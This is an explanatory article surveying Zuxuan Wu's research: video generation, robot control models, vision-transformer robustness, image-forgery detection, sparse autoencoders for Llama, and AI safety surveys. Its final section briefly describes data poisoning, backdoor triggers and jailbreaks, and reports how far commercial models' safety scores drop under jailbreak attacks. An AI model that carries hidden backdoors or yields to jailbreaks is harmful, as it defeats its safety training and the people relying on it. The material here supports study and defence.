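Wu's group also works on video generation. *StableAnimator* (Tu, Xing and colleagues, 2024) turns one photograph of a person and a sequence of skeleton poses into a video of that person making those movements. Earlier programs often changed the person's face. Some repaired it afterwards with face-swapping software, which made the rest of the video look worse.

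StableAnimator is a diffusion model, like the ones that BlockDance speeds up. It uses the face recognition program ArcFace to turn the face in the photograph into a list of numbers, which it feeds into the video model. The layers that keep neighbouring frames consistent also change the statistics of the model's features, so face information designed for still pictures no longer fits. StableAnimator corrects this by giving the face features the same mean and standard deviation as the image features. DCAN, Wu's 2018 method for adapting game images to real streets, used the same formula.

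The program also corrects the face while generating the video, making ten small adjustments at each step to bring the predicted face closer to the photograph. Tu and colleagues justify this with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which describes the best action to take at each moment to maximise a total reward, in this case how closely the face matches.

On a set of TikTok dance videos, StableAnimator scored 0.831 for face similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best earlier model scored 0.479. The score is based on comparing numerical descriptions of faces, and the adjustments improve that same comparison, so the score could overstate the method's performance. However, the adjustments made little difference in a separate test on 100 web videos, where the score was 0.805 with them and 0.782 without.

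Face-swapping software reached almost the same similarity on those web videos, 0.798. StableAnimator's main advantage over it is the quality of the whole video. StableAnimator scored 350 and face swapping 405 on a standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better. In a separate comparison of 30 videos, viewers, mostly university students and staff, preferred StableAnimator's likeness to that of each of seven other models at least 95.8% of the time.

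### Controlling robots with HiMoE-VLA

Wu's work on robot manipulation began with a December 2024 paper on testing robots that follow written instructions, shortly before Fudan opened its embodied AI institute in March 2025. *HiMoE-VLA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with training such robots on recordings from different robots, which come in different formats. Some recordings give the angle of each joint, while others give the movement of the gripper. Adding recordings in a second format can make a model worse at the first.

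HiMoE-VLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and an action module then produces a short series of movements. Much like a diffusion model, the action module starts from random noise. In training it receives a mixture of noise and a recorded action:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

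Here A is the recorded action, ε is the noise, and τ runs from 0 to 1. The module learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. If the recorded value is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the halfway point is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8.

Some layers of this module contain 32 small networks called experts. For each piece of input, a router chooses four of them, and one more expert always runs. The purpose of this conditional computation is to keep incompatible data apart. In the outermost layers, training encourages the router to use similar experts for data in the same format and different experts for other formats. The next layers inward handle other differences, such as the camera angle. The middle layers have no separate experts, so what the module learns from one robot's data can help with another robot.

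The clearest evidence comes from CALVIN, a simulation in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row. When trained on recordings in one format, HiMoE-VLA completed an average of 3.83 tasks, and π0, a leading model from Physical Intelligence, completed 3.81. When Du and colleagues added recordings in a second format, HiMoE-VLA's average rose to 4.01 and π0's fell to 3.55. An ordinary network of similar size to HiMoE-VLA averaged only 3.80 on the mixed data, so the improvement does not come from size alone.

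HiMoE-VLA also did better on real robots. Its average success rate was 75.0% on a one-armed robot, compared with 62.5% for π0, and 63.7% on a two-armed robot, compared with 54.2%. The two-armed comparison seems to rest on few trials, because the rates for individual steps are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts at each task. The rates for passing a cup from one hand to the other, 26.6% for HiMoE-VLA and 13.3% for π0, would then mean four successes and two. With unfamiliar objects, the two-armed robot succeeded 46.7% of the time. Du and colleagues did not measure safety.

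### Who led the projects

In computer science, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. The corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper, is often a supervisor too. By these conventions, Wu led the work on the 2015 framework as a student and supervised StableAnimator and VideoLoom.

| Work | First author | Wu's position | Jiang's position | Company co-authors |
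|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid framework (2015) | Zuxuan Wu | First of 5 | Third, corresponding | None |
| Open-VCLIP (2023) | Zejia Weng | Fourth of 5, corresponding | Last | Meta AI |
| StableAnimator (2024) | Shuyuan Tu | Last of 7 | Not an author | Microsoft Research Asia, Huya |
| HiMoE-VLA (2025) | Zhiying Du | Eighth of 10 | Last | Microsoft Research Asia |
| VideoLoom (2026) | Jiapeng Shi | Last of 5, corresponding | Not an author | None |

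Wu's role in HiMoE-VLA is the hardest to judge. A footnote links the work to a research internship at Microsoft, presumably Du's, and three of the ten authors were at Microsoft Research Asia. Wu may have advised Du at Fudan while Microsoft researchers directed the project, but the author list is not enough to confirm this.

Authorship can also change between versions of the same work. Wu was first author of the 2015 framework but second, after Jiang, on the longer version. Jiang was not an author of StableAnimator but was last author of its 2025 successor, StableAnimator++.

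Wujian Peng, a doctoral student due to graduate in 2027, names Wu as his supervisor on his web page. He marks Wu as corresponding author on three papers that list Jiang last, so Jiang's position does not mean that he supervised the work alone. Peng's page also shows that Wu and Weng contributed equally to the follow-up to Open-VCLIP, a detail missing from dblp.

Peng is also an intern with the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's AI models. His supervisors there are Shuai Bai and Lingchen Meng, the first author of AdaViT. Wu and Bai are the two corresponding authors on a paper that Peng lists for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Wu is the only corresponding author on another of Peng's 2026 papers, for the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition.

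Wu now does much more work without Jiang. In 2022, Jiang co-authored 14 of Wu's 15 preprints, and Wu was last author on one. In 2025, Jiang co-authored 20 of 47, and Wu was last author on 16. Those 16 are the best guide to the research Wu directs himself, and most are about generating or understanding images and video. Wu's part in larger projects is much less clear. For example, he is fifteenth of 19 authors on a January 2026 paper about controlling humanoid robots.

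## Research on robustness, manipulated media and AI safety

The test images in most of Wu's papers look much like the training images. In ordinary use, a vision model also has to handle images that are blurred, noisy, badly compressed or deliberately altered. Robustness is how well the model keeps its accuracy on these images and on others unlike those it was trained on.

Accidental corruption is easier to test for than deliberate alteration. Researchers can add artificial fog to a fixed set of photographs and measure how much any model's accuracy drops. An attacker, however, can search for the change that most harms a particular model, and search again after the owner fixes the flaw. A model that stays accurate in fog may therefore still be easy to attack. Wu has also co-written papers on deliberate attacks, from his student work on fooling object detectors to papers on video models and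 robot controllers that dblp lists for 2024 and 2025.

### Vision transformers and damaged pictures

Tian, Wu and colleagues asked why some vision transformers handle damaged pictures better than others in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022). Their main test was ImageNet-C, which adds damage such as noise, fog and JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs. Each type of damage comes in five strengths, making 75 variations in total (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, 2021).

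Accuracy on clean pictures predicted robustness poorly. Swin-T, the fixed design that roughly matched AdaViT on clean pictures, scored 81.2% on them, while DeiT-S, another small transformer, scored 79.8%. But on damaged pictures, DeiT-S scored 57.2% and Swin-T scored 51.6%.

The second version of PVT, a third family of transformers, was much more robust than the first and had two small design changes. Tian and colleagues tried both changes on DeiT-S and Swin-T. The first makes neighbouring patches overlap. DeiT-S normally cuts a picture into squares 16 pixels wide, and adding one pixel on each side makes them 18 pixels wide without changing the number of patches. The second change adds a convolution to the feed-forward layers, which otherwise process each patch separately. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, using the best amount of overlap for each model.

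| Design | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 51.6% |
| Overlapping patches | 58.9% | 56.1% |
| Convolution in feed-forward layers | 58.9% | 56.7% |

Both changes restore some of the local processing that convolutional networks do. They helped Swin-T far more than DeiT-S, and DeiT-S gained almost nothing from having both at once (59.0%).

Training on difficult noise helped DeiT-S more. In this method, a small network generates noise and the vision model learns to label the noisy pictures:

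min over θ, max over τ: E[L(f(x + n))]

Here f is the vision model with weights θ, τ denotes the noise generator's weights, x is a picture, n is the noise, L is the loss and E is the average over the training pictures. Training adjusts τ to raise the loss, within a limit on the size of the noise, and θ to lower it. Half the pictures stay clean so that the model still works well on pictures without noise.

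This raised the score of DeiT-S on damaged pictures from 57.2% to 62.7%, although longer training without the noise had already raised it to 59.1%. Tian and colleagues then let the generator choose its settings for each picture, using conditional computation, the idea from Wu's doctorate. This added only half a point. Including the two design changes brought the score to 64.7%, still 15 points below the model's accuracy on clean pictures.

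Even with the noise tests left out, the method raised accuracy from 57.1% to 61.0%, but it made the model slightly worse at recognising pictures with fog. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers were less robust than ResNets of similar size when the training set was small, but usually more robust when it was very large. Tian and colleagues trained on the standard ImageNet set, so their design changes may make less difference to models trained on much larger collections.

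### Finding altered regions with ObjectFormer

Wu's group has also built programs to detect pictures altered to deceive people. One of them, ObjectFormer, is designed to detect three kinds of edit: splicing, which pastes in part of another picture; copy-move, which moves or repeats something within the same picture; and removal, which erases something and fills the gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues presented it in *ObjectFormer for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2022), having earlier developed M2TR, which detects forged faces. Junke Wang was first author of the papers on both detectors, and Wu was corresponding author of the ObjectFormer paper.

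A careful editor may hide the join around a pasted object by blurring its edges and matching its colours, but the fine grain of the picture is harder to reproduce. Suppose that camera noise gives four neighbouring pixels the values 10, 12, 10 and 12, while a smooth pasted region has 11, 11, 11 and 11. Both average 11 and look the same to a viewer, but subtracting the average leaves −1, 1, −1 and 1 in the original pixels and all zeros in the pasted ones.

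ObjectFormer does something similar for the whole picture with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine. A filter removes the broad patterns, and the program turns the rest back into a picture:

Xₕ = D⁻¹(F(D(X), α))

In this formula, X is the original picture, D is the transform, F is the filter and α is the cut-off between broad and fine detail. The result, Xₕ, contains only fine detail. Convolutional layers convert X and Xₕ into patches, and a transformer processes the two sets together. It needs the original pixels to identify which patches belong to the same object, and the fine detail to detect whether that object matches its surroundings.

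To find an altered region, ObjectFormer uses 16 object prototypes, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training to represent things in a picture. Each prototype uses attention to collect information from the patches that match it. The prototypes then exchange information, so the program can compare, for example, a person with the wall behind them. Each patch then uses attention to collect information from the prototypes, and its new description reflects how well its object fits with the others.

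The program also looks for the border of the edit by comparing each position with its neighbours:

Sⱼ = (1/k²) Σₘ Sim(Pⱼ, Pₘ)

Here Pⱼ is the description of position j, the sum runs over a small k × k window of positions, and Sim measures how alike two descriptions are. The average tends to be lower where a pasted object meets the background. ObjectFormer repeats this sequence eight times, then outputs one score for whether the picture is altered and a map with a score for every pixel.

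For the initial training, Wang and colleagues used software to paste objects into photographs and to erase parts of Paris street scenes, which another program then filled in. The software could automatically produce the correct map of its own edits, so people did not need to mark them by hand. The training set had about 62,000 images, compared with 100,000 for PSCCNet, the strongest earlier detector.

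The main measure is the chance that the program scores a random altered pixel higher than a random untouched one, so guessing gets 50%. After the initial training, ObjectFormer scored 82.1% on IMD20, a large set of altered photographs, and PSCCNet scored 80.6%. ObjectFormer led on four of the five test sets. On the fifth, Columbia, it scored 95.5% and PSCCNet scored 98.2%, perhaps because PSCCNet's training images resembled that set.

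Wang and colleagues then trained the program further on individual test collections and removed its parts one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version | CASIA | NIST16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ObjectFormer | 88.2% | 99.6% |
| Without fine-detail picture | 75.3% | 88.6% |
| Without comparison of neighbours | 82.7% | 97.2% |
| Without object prototypes | 84.8% | 94.5% |

The fine-detail picture matters most. The prototypes that give ObjectFormer its name add only three to five points.

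ObjectFormer is much better at recognising that a picture has been altered than at outlining the edit. In judging whether whole pictures from CASIA were altered, it scored 99.7% on the same kind of measure, almost level with PSCCNet. Its F1 score for the outlines was 57.9%; this score falls both when the program misses altered pixels and when it flags untouched ones. ObjectFormer is also sensitive to noise. On NIST16, before the further training, fairly light noise cut the pixel score from 87.2% to 79.6%, while shrinking the pictures to a quarter of their width and height lowered it by less than a point.

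### Why detectors miss new forgeries

The same group reviewed the wider field in *Fighting Malicious Media Data* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a survey that appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and, according to dblp, in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2025. It covers both edited photographs and deepfakes, which change a person's face or expression, and identifies generalisation as a major unsolved problem. A detector learns from examples of known forgery methods, but a forger can use a method that was not among them. Most detectors of forged faces do much worse on collections of forgeries they were not trained on.

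Many detectors of manipulated media depend on a particular flaw. Some early face generators were trained on few photographs of closed eyes, so the people in their videos rarely blinked, and researchers built detectors that looked for missing blinks. These detectors are of little use once generators produce normal blinking. Other detectors look for marks left by one family of image generators. ObjectFormer probably has a similar limit, because a fully generated picture has no pasted object that clashes with a real background.

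Fake-image detectors can also fail when websites compress and resize pictures, because this routine processing destroys some of the detail they need. Wang and colleagues show a detector that works on original fake images but fails on compressed copies that look almost the same. Forgers can also make invisible changes to an image to defeat a detector.

The survey describes several partial remedies. Some detectors look for the boundary where a new face meets the original picture, since many forgery methods leave one. Others learn only from real faces and treat anything unusual as a possible fake. Domain adaptation, which Wu used for street scenes in DCAN, can adjust a detector to a new forgery method, but only after someone finds a few examples of it.

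Wu's group also works on the generators, and StableAnimator's more consistent faces remove one of the flaws that a detector might look for.

### Sparse autoencoders and Llama Scope

Wang and colleagues also point out that courts may not accept a neural network's verdict if nobody can explain it. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Wu had a small part in one such project on language models, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Wu is tenth of twelve authors, and the paper lists Zhengfu He and Xipeng Qiu as contacts, so the project is best treated as theirs.

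They studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. After each layer, Llama represents each token as 4,096 numbers called activations. One of these numbers alone rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model has more concepts than numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Only a few concepts should matter for any one token, however. A sparse autoencoder makes use of this by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set:

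f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Here x is the list of activations, f(x) gives the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those features. Wₑ, bₑ, W_d and b_d are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the pattern of activations for one feature. A standard sparse autoencoder learns by reducing

L = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

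The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Llama Scope drops the penalty and keeps only the 50 strongest features. If it kept only two, and four features had strengths of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1, it would rebuild the activations as five times the first pattern plus three times the second, plus b_d. After training, He and colleagues replaced this rule with a threshold that keeps 50 features on average, so strong features no longer exclude others that are also relevant.

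They trained 256 networks, two at each of four places in each of Llama's 32 layers. One network in each pair has about 32,000 features and the other about 131,000, for a total of about 21 million. A quarter of the networks are transcoders, a variant that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input instead of rebuilding the input.

He and colleagues measured quality on 50 million tokens of text that they had kept out of training. They counted active features, where fewer is better, and calculated the explained variance:

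EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

If ‖x‖² is 100 and the squared error is 20, the explained variance is 0.8. Keeping only the strongest features cut the number in use from about 150 to 50, and reconstruction was at least as good as with the standard design.

A third measure replaces Llama's activations with the rebuilt ones and checks how much worse Llama predicts the next token. For one large autoencoder near the middle of the model, the loss rose by 0.162, which is like lowering the probability of the right token by about 15%. The features therefore miss some information that Llama uses.

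These measures do not show whether people can understand the features. To test this, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 768 features, and asked it to describe the feature and rate how clear the pattern was. They also checked some by hand. About 10% had no discernible pattern. One of the larger autoencoders had a feature specifically for Brexit, while the closest match in a smaller one was a general feature for historical movements. The test may make features look clearer than they are, because it leaves out passages that activate them only weakly.

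In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were the same between runs. Autoencoders that keep the strongest features, as Llama Scope's do, varied more than the standard kind. Llama Scope's features are therefore one useful way to break down the model's activations, but another training run would probably produce a rather different list.

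### Surveys and tests of AI safety

Wu also co-authored two large safety projects led by Xingjun Ma of Fudan. The first, *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is a research review. Its April 2026 version covers 706 papers and has 48 authors, with Wu seventeenth. It covers models including language models, several kinds of vision and vision-language models, image generators, and agents, which use a large model to carry out tasks.

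The survey sorts the threats to these models by type. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and in a backdoor attack the model misbehaves only when it receives a secret trigger. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. Other attacks steal the model or its data, or make it waste time and energy. Ma and colleagues also review the known defences against each type. The open problems they list include the need for better safety tests and for defences that work at large scale.

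The second project tested commercial models in January 2026. The first version of *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered seven models, but the title listed on dblp names only six, omitting ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. Wu is nineteenth of 21 authors. The table shows the first version's text scores for the four language models named in both titles, with higher scores meaning safer models. The rules in the last column include the EU AI Act.

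| Model | Standard tests | Jailbreak attacks | 18 languages | Following rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

GPT-5.2 led in every column, but even its score fell by 37 points under attack. Ma and colleagues rank Grok last or nearly last throughout, although it came second under attack. Grok's score for the 18 languages may be a copying error, because it is identical to its score for following rules, 45.97%, and Doubao, which the report ranks fifth on languages, scored higher, at 51.75%.

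Ma and colleagues also conclude that attacks substantially weaken all the models on tasks that combine images and text, but their average scores do not support this. GPT-5.2 scored 92.1% on the standard image-and-text tests and 97.2% under attack, and Grok's score hardly changed. Gemini and Qwen lost only four to seven points.

The other two models generate images. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 60.0% on standard tests and 54.0% under attack, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 fell from 47.9% to 19.7%. All these results apply only to the versions available in January 2026.

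The report calls for standard safety tests, and *Safety at Scale* calls for international cooperation on safety. Both have many authors, so these positions are weak evidence of Wu's personal views on AI risk or governance.
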